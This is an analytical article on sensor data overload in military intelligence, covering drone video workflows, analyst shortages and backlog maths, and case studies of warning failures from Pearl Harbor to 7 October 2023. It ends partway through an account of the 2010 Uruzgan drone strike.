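# Sensor data overload in military command centres and intelligence analysis

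## How surveillance data reach an analyst, and why much goes unreviewed

Sensor data overload occurs when a military command or intelligence agency collects more material from drones, satellites, radars and intercepted communications than its staff can examine. Armed forces use the term intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) for both the collection of information by sensors and its use by commanders. Since the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq began, collection has grown much faster than the workforce that makes the data usable to commanders.

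Armed forces increasingly use software called triage filters to score or rank incoming sensor data, so that a human reviewer sees some items first and may never see others. A person usually still judges the items the filter puts forward. The main question about these systems is how much of the judgment the software has already made by then. That is hard to answer without knowing how data reached analysts before the filters were introduced, and where backlogs formed. American drone video from around 2010 is a well-documented case.

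### One hour of drone video

*The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012) describes the route taken by video from the Predator, a drone that the US Air Force flew over Afghanistan and Iraq. The Air Force sponsored the study, which Lance Menthe, Amado Cordova and colleagues wrote at RAND, a non-profit research institution.

An hour of drone video begins with tasking, the decision about where to point the camera. Usually the commander of a ground unit wants something watched, such as a stretch of road. Planners assign the commander a patrol, in which several aircraft take turns providing round-the-clock coverage. A separate order assigns one of a dozen or so ground stations around the world to view the video. Much already goes unseen at this stage because the Predator's camera, which crews compared to a soda straw, covers only tens or hundreds of square metres at full resolution.

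In the next stage, collection, a team near the war zone launches the aircraft, and then a pilot and a sensor operator take over by satellite link, typically sitting together at a base in Nevada. They are the first to see the video, and the sensor operator steers the camera to meet the ground commander's needs. At 30 frames a second, an hour of video contains 108,000 frames.

The remaining steps are called processing, exploitation and dissemination (PED). Processing converts the signal into a form that people can work with, which takes seconds for live video. Exploitation is the analysis, which happens at the ground station. One imagery analyst must watch the screen continuously. A second communicates with the pilot, the sensor operator and the unit on the ground, mostly by typing in several chat rooms at once, and a supervisor oversees both analysts. The official crew was seven, but larger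 stations usually had only three or four people.

Dissemination, the delivery of the result, happened mostly through those chat messages. If the analyst saw two men digging beside the road, the unit read about it moments later. The written report that followed largely recorded what the crew had already told the unit.

Video also went straight to troops on the ground, who had terminals that could receive it, and to command centres, which displayed the feeds on the wall. *Information Dominance or Information Overload?* (Campo, 2010), a paper by an Air Force major at the US Naval War College, describes the air operations centre for Iraq and Afghanistan, where seven Predator feeds and a weather feed flanked two large maps. Many centres watched such video with no prior analysis. As a warning, Campo cites General Tommy Franks, who ran the Afghan campaign in 2001. In its opening hours, Franks noticed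 on a Predator feed that bombers had not hit three targets near Kandahar, and he angrily concluded that his air commander was ignoring his priorities. The bombers might equally have been late, been diverted or missed, and the raw video could not show which. Later that night, Franks spent more than 90 minutes on one suspected Taliban convoy, at times talking directly to the drone's operator about fuel and picture quality.

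Half a dozen people or more might have watched this hour of video, all with one unit's question in mind. A briefing by NIMA, the former US imagery and mapping agency, distinguishes real-time viewing, in which the analyst extracts what someone needs within seconds, from follow-on exploitation, which happens afterwards. Follow-on exploitation requires someone to be able to find the footage again. The RAND team, which had studied reality-television production for ideas, found that production staff logged and tagged nearly all their video for later search. The team urged the Air Force to build a comparable database.

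### What the other sensors demand

An hour of full-motion video takes an hour to watch, and the part that matters may last ten seconds.

Still images from satellites or high-flying aircraft take more attention the larger the area they cover. Nothing moves, so analysts can work at their own pace, but they have to search a frame in which nearly everything is irrelevant. It helps greatly to know what the place looked like last week. Customers of the satellite company Maxar have traditionally asked about a specific area, but the company described to GovExec (2024) a newer service that alerts government analysts when something changes in a place that few people are watching. This is convenient, but it also means the supplier has started to choose what analysts look at.

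Radar works at night and through cloud, but one type produces images that don't look like photographs and take training to read. Another shows only that something is moving, as a point on a map, and somebody then has to aim a camera there to learn whether it is an army lorry or a bus. Telling one contact from another also takes work. In 2009 the submarine USS *Hartford* collided with another American ship, USS *New Orleans*, in the Strait of Hormuz, injuring 15 sailors. A senior officer partly blamed watchstanders who had failed to recognise the sensor data. RAND's *How Do We Deal with a Flood of Data?* (2014) treats the accident as a failure to tell radar contacts apart.

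Signals intelligence covers intercepted communications and other emissions. Understanding what is said in a call takes a listener who knows the language and, preferably, the speakers. Metadata, the record of who called whom, when and from where, takes up far less space and is much easier for software to process. Even drones known for video need many signals analysts. The 2012 RAND study listed 23 of them, alongside 30 video analysts, for a single Predator or Reaper patrol.

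### How much data, and how many analysts

Demand for drone video rose quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Mitchell Institute (2021) notes that demand for processing data from high-altitude aircraft rose with it. According to Campo, Predators and Reapers were sending back nearly 1,000 hours of video a day by May 2010. This is consistent with his figure of 40 patrols, which would produce 960 hours a day if flown around the clock.

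Earlier that year Lieutenant General David Deptula, then the Air Force's head of ISR, had predicted that the military would find itself "swimming in sensors and drowning in data". Air Force Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* (2012) printed the line over two charts from RAND. The first shows patrols growing steadily towards 65, and the second shows the number of separate camera views rising from a few dozen to nearly 4,000 by 2015, almost entirely because of planned wide-area cameras that would each supply many views at once.

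A famous estimate of how many analysts the Air Force would need probably comes from that second chart, and it was never a measured requirement. Lieutenant General Larry James, who later held Deptula's post, told a conference in the early 2010s that by 2016 the Air Force would need more than 100,000 analysts to process everything its aircraft collected. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he was citing a RAND study. This was probably the 2012 study, which multiplies 30 video analysts per view by 3,900 views and gets 117,000 people, about a third of the active-duty Air Force. The total would fall by about half with the crews that stations actually used. Menthe and his colleagues called it a fictitious "scare number" and used it to show that the Air Force could not go on staffing each new view as if it were a whole drone.

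Isaac Porche and colleagues at RAND wrote in *Data Flood* (2014) that as little as 5 percent of the data from ISR platforms reached the Navy analysts who needed to see them. For analysts aboard ship, a large part of the problem was the connection. A single flight by one of the Navy's new surveillance drones could yield 10 to 20 terabytes, and ships had slow links that they shared with other users. Adding analysts on board would not have sped up the downloads.

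In 2022, Maxar's chief technology officer told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's satellite images. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) includes the estimate. At that rate, a customer would need about 31,000 analysts (85 × 365) to keep up with the images. Maxar says it collects more than 3.8 million square kilometres of imagery a day, so each analyst would have to review about 120 square kilometres daily, somewhat more than the area of Paris. That seems a plausible pace, perhaps even a brisk one. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the American agency responsible for such imagery, has a workforce of about 16,000, according to its director's remarks at the Council on Foreign Relations, and by no means all of them are analysts.

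The older figures are out of date, and the newer evidence of scale is mostly indirect. CSIS says that there are no precise public data on the military backlog before automation, that the Pentagon's own drones and satellites collect far more than Maxar's, and that Maxar has added many satellites since 2022. It also reports that the Maven Smart System, the map-based platform on which US commands now combine their feeds, used 179 data sources at one headquarters in 2024 and has used significantly more since.

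Sources conflict on how much surveillance data goes unreviewed. The 2012 RAND study says that Air Force analysts had to observe all the motion imagery collected. CSIS says that drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock with nobody reviewing the result, and the Intelligence Science Board, a government advisory body quoted in RAND's Navy study, wrote in 2008 that much of what the Defense Department collected was "never reviewed". Scope may explain part of the conflict, since the rule RAND described applied to one service's live video, while the board was writing about the whole department, including its intercepts. "Reviewed" can also mean different things. An analyst may watch an hour of video live for signs of an ambush, and the same hour may never be checked for a car that proves important a month later.

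### What happens when more arrives than people can read

If *a* hours of video arrive each day and staff can review only *c* hours, the backlog after *t* days is (*a* − *c*) × *t* hours, and it grows without limit. With 1,000 hours arriving and capacity for 800, the backlog grows by 200 hours a day and reaches 73,000 hours after a year. If reviewers took everything in order, video that arrived at the end of that year would wait 91 days for review, and a unit that needed it to answer a question about a road would wait just as long.

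Backlogs form even when average capacity matches average arrivals, because arrivals are uneven. RAND describes almost hourly swings in workload at the ground stations, caused by weather, maintenance and time zones. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with random arrivals and random job lengths, the average number of jobs waiting or under way is *r*/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of capacity in use. That average rises from one job at 50 percent of capacity to 19 at 95 percent. To provide quick answers, a station therefore needs analysts who are idle some of the time, which is difficult to justify in a budget.

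RAND used a model to project that if the Navy kept adding sensors and changed nothing else, then as soon as 2016 its analysts would no longer complete even a minimum number of tasks in the time allowed. The projection is little evidence of what the Navy's analysts actually experienced in 2016.

In the long run, the staff can review at most the fraction *c*/*a* of what arrives, or 80 percent in the example. Reordering the work can't raise that fraction, but it can change which material gets reviewed. An agency can drop the oldest material first. It can drop material by priority, but then whatever nobody asked about goes unread, and surprises tend to be found there. Or it can have software score everything and send people the highest-scoring items. Agencies were therefore choosing what to ignore long before they used algorithms, though they made many of these choices by issuing tasking orders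 or leaving files unopened, and nobody had to defend them as decisions.

Herbert Simon, the economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, argued in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce and an organisation has to decide how to allocate it. On this view, the 90 minutes Franks spent on the convoy were a large loss because they took up the attention of the one person directing the war.

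The estimates for Maxar and the Air Force count the labour of looking at everything, but they do not show that the unreviewed material was worth reviewing. Nobody needs every square kilometre of ocean examined daily. The 2012 RAND study makes a version of this objection when it argues that requirements should be stated as intelligence delivered to a unit, instead of as a quantity of video to be watched. The criticism is fair, but somebody still has to decide which material can be skipped, and be sure of that without looking at it.

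### Why hiring, better tasking and collecting less did not close the gap

Hiring enough analysts is difficult because an extra camera view costs little to collect but needs a whole crew to watch it. Counting leave and shifts, one continuous Predator or Reaper patrol already required up to 192 people, 84 of them in processing, exploitation and dissemination. Cameras are cheap compared with the aircraft that carry them, and in the same study, RAND expected each future aircraft to collect many more views. According to RAND's shorter 2014 account, the Navy had no plans to add analysts. Pellicano and Duff, engineers at an Army research centre, write in *Sensor overload* (2018) that there "are not, and never will be, enough analysts".

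One obvious way to review more footage with the same staff is to give each analyst more screens. The security industry does this, but missed incidents are more serious for a patrol than for a shop. RAND looked for evidence on how well it works and found a set of British experiments from the early 1970s, in which observers watched staged prison footage for suspicious behaviour. With one screen they caught every incident. With four or nine screens they caught 83 to 84 percent, and with 16 they caught 64 percent or fewer. Performance also dropped in the second hour of watching. The prison footage was much busier than typical night footage of an Afghan road, so the exact percentages may not carry over. Still, Campo reaches a similar limit from laboratory work on visual memory, which suggests that people can follow changes in about four scenes at once.

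Navy analysts mostly worked on whatever came up near them, so one site could be overloaded while another had time to spare. RAND fed a year of operational data into a model in which sites shared tasks across a region, or across the world, according to who was free. Sharing raised productivity by using idle time. But as RAND added sensors to the model, analysts eventually fell behind under every arrangement, including global sharing, because there was no idle time left to use.

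Analysts spent much of their day on work other than analysis. Navy analysts told RAND that they spent 80 percent of their time looking for the right data and 20 percent looking at them. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was the founding director of Project Maven, put the split at 97 percent gathering and 3 percent analysing in an interview that CSIS quotes. Both figures are rules of thumb, but they suggest that better data systems could free a lot of time for analysis. The obstacles included separate databases for separate sensors, incompatible software, and networks at different levels of secrecy. If the Navy's figure were literally true, an analyst who never had to search could review five times as much data, but growth in collection on the scale of the Air Force's chart would cancel out that gain.

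Collecting less data is the remedy that commanders like least. Campo quotes the Secretary of the Air Force as saying that they expect awareness at every hour of every day, and that he did not expect this to change. The Air Force had planned to level off at 50 patrols, but a Pentagon review then raised the goal to 65. The demand is partly habit, but there is also a reasonable argument for it, since nobody knows beforehand which hour will matter and footage that was never recorded can't be searched. RAND's Navy study proposed switching sensors on only when something cued them, which saves bandwidth and attention but requires another sensor, or a person, to supply the cue. Pellicano and Duff observe that when data sit unprocessed, forces sometimes collect the same thing twice, which can add to the backlog.

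The remaining option was software. James told his audience that people could not keep watching video all day and that the service would have to "let the machine do all that", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Another RAND study, *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)* (Cordova, Millard and colleagues, 2013), recommended more modest systems that would direct analysts to the significant frames. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, its programme to apply machine learning to surveillance data.

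Simon argued that an automated system reduces the information load on an organisation only if it takes in more information than it gives out. A detector that marks every vehicle in every frame and sends all the marks to an analyst does not meet this condition. A detector that does meet it must withhold some information from the analyst, and RAND warned in 2012 that nobody yet fully understood how fast or accurate such a detector would have to be.

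## Warning failures blamed on too much information, from Pearl Harbor to 7 October 2023

Much of the worry about unreviewed surveillance data is that it may already contain the warning of an attack. That fear owes a good deal to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a study of how Japan surprised the United States on 7 December 1941. She argued that Washington had the relevant evidence but failed to recognise it among a much larger amount of irrelevant evidence. Wohlstetter, who worked at RAND, had finished the book five years before it was published. According to The New York Sun's obituary, *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had blocked it, although she had used only public documents.

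Her theory probably explains only part of what happened at Pearl Harbor, and it explains very little about the Hamas attack of 2023. This weakens the case for better filtering, which would be the natural remedy if surprise attacks generally succeeded as she describes.

### Pearl Harbor: three signals and the noise around them

Wohlstetter uses "signal" to mean evidence that points to a particular enemy move, and "noise" to mean evidence that points somewhere else or nowhere. American codebreakers could read Japan's main diplomatic cipher in 1941, so Washington had plenty of signals and noise.

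On 24 September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each. Army codebreakers had translated the message by 9 October. But Japanese consulates were also reporting on ships at Manila, Panama and the American west coast, and officers in Washington saw the request as another example of the same thoroughness. Nobody forwarded it to Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet there.

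At the start of December the Japanese navy changed its radio call signs, and Kimmel's intelligence officer could no longer locate its aircraft carriers. The carriers had also gone silent in July, when they were apparently waiting in home waters while other forces moved south. He supposed they were waiting there again.

Shortly after seven on the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, two privates at a radar station on Oahu detected a very large group of aircraft about 130 miles to the north. The lieutenant who took their call knew that American bombers were on their way from California, and he told them not to worry about it.

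History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* lists other targets that American intelligence considered plausible, including Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines, and notes that earlier false alarms had made the country less alert. American intelligence had very little data by the standards of a drone ground station, and much of the noise was good intelligence about other real dangers. Japan attacked the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor. A filter that ranked messages by their relevance to a coming war would have correctly put South-East Asia at the top.

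### Kahn, Betts and Dahl

David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, argued that there was no decisive signal to find. In *The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor* (1991) he pointed out that no intercept mentioned an attack on the base. Tokyo had not told its diplomats about the plan, so the Americans could not discover it by reading the diplomatic cipher, and they could not yet read the Japanese navy's main operational code. Northridge, in *Pearl Harbor*, a once-classified CIA essay, agrees that nobody suspected the Japanese fleet was near the base, but he blames national stereotypes and wishful thinking.

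The US Navy had collected some relevant evidence, however. It had intercepted many of the coded naval messages, and when its cryptanalysts decrypted them after the war, they found some that concerned the strike force's preparations. The messages had gone unread because nobody could break the code in time, and better sorting wouldn't have changed that.

Kahn's argument also leaves out evidence with no explicit content, such as the carriers' silence. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, used a statistical model to argue that this silence was informative and that officers misread it. The reasoning is Bayesian, meaning that one starts with a probability and revises it according to how well each explanation predicts the new evidence. As an invented example, suppose an officer gives the carriers 1 chance in 50 of heading for Hawaii, or odds of 1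 to 49. If silence is five times as likely on a secret voyage as in home waters, the odds become 5 to 49, or about 9 percent. That is too low for a prediction, but with a fleet at anchor it might well justify sending patrol aircraft north. An officer who remembered July could reasonably have put the ratio closer to one, and the silence would then have barely changed his estimate.

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the collectors of raw information seldom make the crucial mistakes. Analysts sometimes make them, but the decision-makers who use the analysis make them most often, because they are busy and already have a policy that depends on certain beliefs. He also thought that some failures were unavoidable, because evidence about an enemy's intentions is ambiguous and each remedy creates new problems. An agency that warns more readily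 will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and commanders then start to discount its warnings. Israel partly mobilised in the spring of 1973 for an attack that did not come, which made mobilising harder to argue for that October, when Egypt and Syria did attack.

Erik Dahl, a former US naval intelligence officer, compared failures with successes in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). His main example of success is Midway, six months after Pearl Harbor. By then codebreakers in Hawaii could read part of the Japanese naval code and knew that an attack was coming at a place called "AF". To test their guess that this was Midway, they had the island report by uncoded radio that its water plant had broken down. They soon read a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water. Kimmel's successor, Admiral Chester Nimitz, believed his codebreakers despite doubts in Washington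 and had carriers waiting. Dahl concludes that general warnings are common but rarely lead to action, and that prevention needs a specific, tactical warning and a leader willing to accept it.

Dahl's account seems to me to fit 1941 best. Kimmel had received an explicit "war warning" on 27 November, but it named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo as possible targets, so he mainly lacked intelligence that Pearl Harbor was one. Missing intelligence and mistaken expectations contributed most to the failure. Poor sharing contributed less, though Kimmel never saw the request to map his harbour, and the volume of information mattered least. A better filter might have picked out that request, which was unusually detailed, but somebody would still have had to believe it meant an air raid.

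### The Detroit airliner, 25 December 2009

Too much information is a much stronger explanation for the failure to warn of the attempted bombing of Northwest Airlines Flight 253. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to detonate a concealed explosive as the aircraft descended towards Detroit. The explosive caught fire but did not explode, and other people on board overpowered him. The Yemen-based group al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP) had organised the plot.

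The White House (2010) released a summary of its review within two weeks. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) followed in May. A third account, the Intelligence Community Review Panel's *Report to the Director of National Intelligence* (2010), stayed secret until the government released a redacted version in 2015. Together, the three accounts allow a fairly detailed reconstruction of events.

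On 18 November 2009, Abdulmutallab's father met officials at the US embassy in Abuja, Nigeria. He feared that his son had come under the influence of religious extremists, and said his son planned to stay in Yemen for years to study Islamic law. He gave the officials copies of his son's passports, but did not explicitly link his son to terrorism and could not name the extremists.

A State Department officer then checked whether the son held a US visa, but left one letter out of the surname. The officer did not search by passport number or use the tool that searches for variant spellings, so the check missed his valid visa. The embassy sent a cable to Washington anyway, and embassy officials recommended putting him on the No Fly List.

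At CIA headquarters, an officer ran the name through a system that held only the CIA's own messages and found nothing. The agency's Counterterrorism Center searched a database with reports from many agencies, but the search was so limited that it missed the key ones.

Other reports about the plot had been arriving since mid-October. Most of their text is still secret, but the panel's account shows that at least one contained part of Abdulmutallab's name and biographical details that matched those his father had given. Another described an unnamed associate of AQAP who was almost certainly Abdulmutallab. The committee's chairman and vice-chairman, Feinstein and Bond, said after a closed hearing that some signals intelligence never reached the proper places. The CIA drafted a report on the father's information but did not send it out until after the attack.

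Officials had read some of this material. The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which Congress had created to bring terrorism intelligence together, highlighted one of the reports in a video conference on 1 December and wrote about it for policymakers on 10 December. John Brennan, the president's counterterrorism adviser, told reporters that officials had seen a plot developing but did not know it involved sending Abdulmutallab to the United States, according to The Washington Times (2010).

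The watch-list rules required some sign that a person was planning attacks, joining a terrorist group or supporting one, and the account from Abdulmutallab's father did not qualify on its own. Officials instead entered Abdulmutallab in a general database of terrorist identities, which did not stop anyone from flying. The NCTC's watch-listing office processed what other agencies sent and did not normally look for more information. The panel found that people at each stage assumed somebody else had done so. American customs officers did pick his name out of a list based on the embassy's cable, and planned to interview him when he landed.

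The Senate Intelligence Committee counted 14 points of failure, none of which was simply an excess of reports. Four were searches that officials omitted or made too narrowly, three were reports that did not reach people who needed them, and three were failures to connect reports that analysts could see. Two came from the rules for listing suspects. Of the last two, one was that the NSA did not pursue collection opportunities, and the other was that analysts were preoccupied with attacks inside Yemen.

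The White House said that information sharing did not appear to have contributed to the failure. ASIS's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010) reports that Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, who had led the inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, also blamed analysis. CBS News' *Failures in Christmas Attack Mirror 9/11* noted that the committee disagreed. The dispute is partly about what counts as a sharing problem. The White House classed the CIA's late report as human error, but the report also went unshared during the five weeks it sat in draft. An FBI analyst could not open relevant files because her account was set up wrongly, which is hard to call anything but a sharing problem.

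The volume of data caused problems mainly by making searches laborious. NCTC analysts had more than 28 separate databases and systems, most with their own log-on, and had to search each one before comparing the results. In additional views attached to the committee's report, Senators Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr wrote that several analysts had struggled to fit such searches around their daily work. The Intelligence Community Review Panel thought "connect the dots" was too simple a description and borrowed Wohlstetter's language instead, describing clues submerged in thousands of messages a day. But the panel found that searches combining terms such as "Umar Farouk" and Nigeria would have cut the reports to a manageable number.

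Better software would therefore probably have helped. A search that tolerated misspellings should have found the visa, and a standing alert could have matched the father's details with the earlier reports. The panel also suggested a triage algorithm that would build a dossier on each suspect, give it a preliminary score against the watch-list criteria and pass it to an analyst. The panel judged that there was enough intelligence to nominate Abdulmutallab for the No Fly List, but was less sure that officials would have approved the nomination under the rules as they understood them.

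The panel expected looser listing rules to produce a surge of false matches among the more than 1.2 million travellers who tried to enter the United States each day. It noted that nominations had risen sharply since Christmas and that warnings had become so common that they risked creating a new noise problem.

### 7 October 2023: the plan that officers had read

Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan before the group attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people. According to ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, Israeli intelligence found a conceptual version in 2018 and a more detailed one, which officers called "Jericho Wall", in May 2022. The later version described an attack that would overrun the army's Gaza Division and nearby communities. Most of the senior officers who discussed it thought Hamas was describing forces it hoped to build one day. Herzi Halevi,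 who became chief of staff in January 2023, has said he learned of the plan only after the war began.

One analyst did take the plan literally. Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in *The New York Times* in November 2023 that a veteran of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, had warned colleagues that July about a Hamas exercise that closely followed the plan. She argued that the plan was meant to start a war. A colonel in the Gaza Division praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Her warning had therefore passed through every filter and reached an officer who could act on it.

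The evidence on the night before the attack was more ambiguous. The army and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, said in 2024 that they had noticed several signs, including Hamas operatives activating dozens of Israeli SIM cards. Operatives had done the same before without attacking. The activations were noise in Wohlstetter's sense, but an officer who took Jericho Wall seriously would have had reason to interpret them differently.

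The official inquiries attributed little of the failure to a shortage of information. TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'* reports that the army's expert committee found that units already held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" and that the army did not raise its readiness despite the warning. Roni Numa, a retired general, led a separate inquiry into the handling of Hamas's "Jericho Wall" plan, and its preliminary conclusions agree with the committee's. They deserve some caution because they are reported second-hand in *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*, an account by the Palestinian outlet Felesteen of a broadcast by Kan, Israel's public broadcaster. Numa's team blamed a belief, held under three successive chiefs of staff, that Israel had deterred Hamas.

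The same account contains the best argument that information handling mattered too. Reports of a plan to break through the division's defences had arrived since 2016 or 2017, and Hamas had updated the plan in 2019. The senior officers who discussed the 2022 document did not know about the earlier versions, so they treated it as new rather than as the latest stage of several years' work. They could have found the earlier versions with a decent search of old files. That might have made the plan harder to dismiss, though officers who were sure that Hamas was deterred could have explained away a series of documents as well as a single one.

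Numa also criticised the army's reliance on technology, and Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) centres on this criticism. He was astonished that serious people in some units had thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners. A transcript can lose the tone and cultural references that a skilled listener relies on, and a reviewer who has only the transcript cannot tell what is missing. In these remarks he does not identify an intercept that Israel misread for this reason, so they support a general concern better than they explain the attack. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, also blames confidence in technology over cultural understanding, along with groupthink and contempt for the enemy, and finds the same pattern in Israel's surprise in 1973.

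The warning failure of 7 October was caused mainly by preconceptions. Poor sharing of intelligence with superiors and from one year to the next made it worse, and the volume of information had little to do with it. A better filter would have delivered the warning to people who had already rejected it. A filter built around their priorities might have been worse than none, because it would have ranked Hamas's exercises as routine before the analyst saw them.

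The army closed its own investigations at a conference on 4 October 2026, according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026). *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7* (Fabian, 2026) reports that the chief of staff also gave the analyst a certificate of appreciation there. Israel still has no state commission of inquiry, which could also examine the political leadership. Critics fear that evidence will disappear and memories will fade before one is set up, according to *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026).

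### Why the signals look clearer afterwards

Readers of these accounts already know which reports mattered, a problem Wohlstetter stressed. In *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (1965), she remarked that after only three years the atmosphere before the Cuban missile crisis was already almost as hard to recall as that of 1941.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested the effect in 1975. He gave people a description of an obscure historical conflict and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely, on the evidence given, than those who were not. The difference persisted when he asked them to answer as though they had not been told.

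Inquiries are also prone to selection bias, because they start with an attack and search backwards for warnings. With enough reports on file, they will nearly always find some. The officer on duty had to judge how often a report like this one comes before an attack. Suppose an office receives 40 equally alarming reports a year, and over ten years one of the 400 proves true. Investigators will study that report and ask why it was missed, but they have little reason to publish the other 399, which made it easy to miss.

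The Senate Intelligence Committee's investigation of the Detroit case included a note on hindsight, which recorded officials' objection that the relevant reports had been among thousands of others and that other threats had seemed more pressing. The Intelligence Community Review Panel, which also investigated the case, admitted that laying out the relevant reports one after another makes detection look easier than it is, but still thought that analysts could have made the connections.

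The argument that warnings look clear only in hindsight is a weaker defence for the Israeli officers, because the analyst wrote her warning three months before the attack and they rejected it at the time. But a fair judgment of them also depends on how many equally confident warnings about Hamas had been false alarms, and the published findings do not include that number.

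## How crews and analysts misread live drone video: Uruzgan 2010 and Kabul 2021

People can also misread information they are looking straight at. On 21 February 2010, in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, American crews and analysts watched three vehicles on live drone video for about three and a half hours. They mistook the civilian passengers for Taliban fighters, and a ground commander who relied on them ordered helicopters to destroy the vehicles. On 29 August 2021, American forces followed an aid worker's car around Kabul for about eight hours before killing him and nine members of his family.

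Transcripts of the Uruzgan strike show that the drone crew received the reports that should have stopped the attack, discussed them and explained them away. This suggests that information overload, which officials later blamed, did not cause the strike. Overload may account for more of what went wrong in Kabul, but there too the decisive mistake came early, when analysts linked the wrong car to a threat. Much of what they saw afterwards seemed to confirm that link.

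### Who was watching in Uruzgan

At about 3 a.m. a US Special Forces team landed near the village of Khod with several dozen Afghan police and soldiers to look for a suspected bomb factory. While they waited for daylight to begin the search, they picked up radio messages calling Taliban fighters together for an attack.

At 04:54 the crew of an AC-130 gunship protecting the team found three vehicles five or six kilometres to the north, heading roughly towards Khod. The team's air controller, who spoke to the aircraft on the ground commander's behalf, replied that the vehicles were "bad" and that they would have to work on getting enough evidence to attack. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) recounts these first exchanges. Holder (2021) points out in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* that nothing in the intercepted messages explicitly referred to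 these vehicles. The gunship's infrared sensors showed the passengers only as hot spots, so its crew suggested that a Predator drone take a closer look.

The conversations are on record because Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the strike for the US command in Kabul, collected about 2,000 pages of interviews, transcripts and maps. The file was published in 28 parts as the Department of Defense's *Uruzgan Investigation* (2011). The geographer Derek Gregory used it to reconstruct the night almost minute by minute in *Under Afghan Skies (3)* (Geographical Imaginations).

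At least four groups watched the Predator's video. A pilot, a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator flew the drone from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Image analysts called screeners worked at Hurlburt Field in Florida. According to ZNetwork, one analyst there watched the screen while another typed conclusions, which the screeners sent to the coordinator by chat. Special operations headquarters at Kandahar and Bagram, in Afghanistan, also had the feed on their walls.

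The ground commander, who would decide whether to attack, could not see the vehicles and depended on what the drone crew told his controller by radio, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*. The screeners, whose job was to interpret the video, had no direct line to him, so the crew filtered their assessments before they reached him.

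### What the screeners reported and what the commander heard

The transcripts allow a comparison of the screeners' main assessments with the pilot's radio messages.

| Time | What the Florida screeners reported | What the pilot told the ground controller |
|---|---|---|
| 05:36–05:38 | At least one child near an SUV, then two children | A possible rifle and two possible children |
| 05:40–05:41 | A man helping a child into the SUV | Potential use of human shields |
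| 07:10 | The vehicles seemed to be leaving the area and were too far from US forces to be flanking them | Nothing about this assessment |
| 07:38–07:40 | 21 men, no women and two children, later revised to one adolescent | 21 men, no women and two possible children, then early teens, then one adolescent |

The first report of a child annoyed the crew. The sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot asked why the screeners were so quick to identify children and so slow to identify a rifle. The pilot then added the word "possible" before passing the report on. He later told McHale that the crew did this when they were unsure about a screener's call. An intelligence sergeant at Bagram insisted that every child reported before the strike had been described as "possible", but none of the entries the sergeant read from the chat log included the word.

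The message about human shields followed what looked to the crew like a scuffle in the back of the pickup truck. The crew may have been reinterpreting the event that the screeners had described as a man helping a child. The pilot did not ask the screeners before he made the report.

The crew also treated ordinary behaviour as evidence. When they could not see weapons, the pilot supposed that the men had hidden them under their clothes. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, a crew member remarked that this was what the Taliban do. Devout Muslims in general do the same, so the prayers were almost no help in identifying these people. At about 06:30 the crew and the screeners agreed that they could see two rifles, but according to Holder, the passengers had no weapons.

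Shortly before 07:00 two F-15 jets flew over, and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The controller wondered whether they were trying to get round his team's flank or avoid contact, and the pilot said he could not tell yet. The lead screener was more confident that they were not flanking the team, because they had driven past every road that would have let them circle back. The coordinator told her it was too soon to say, and the crew never passed on her assessment. The pilot later defended withholding it as "the most conservative call", saying it kept the troops on the ground safe. One of McHale's officers, a former brigade commander, took a conservative call to mean holding fire.

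At 07:38 the controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed they were about 12, and the screeners agreed that they were adolescents. The controller then said that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous, although nobody had seen a child with a weapon.

Officers at Kandahar came closest to preventing the strike. Soon after 08:00 they had a military lawyer look at the feed. He asked for the distance between the vehicles and the team, which a sergeant measured as 12.8 kilometres. He concluded that nothing in the video indicated hostile intent, and the likely presence of children also concerned him. His battalion commander agreed to send Apache helicopters to stop the vehicles so that troops could search them and question the passengers.

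Nobody told the ground commander about this plan. To reach him, Kandahar had to send a chat message to the crew in Nevada, who would radio his controller, who would ask him to switch on a satellite phone. The commander insisted that he had told Kandahar between 08:20 and 08:30 that he was about to attack. An officer there insisted that they would have stopped him if he had. McHale's team could not settle the matter because its transcripts of the commander's messages ended at 06:50.

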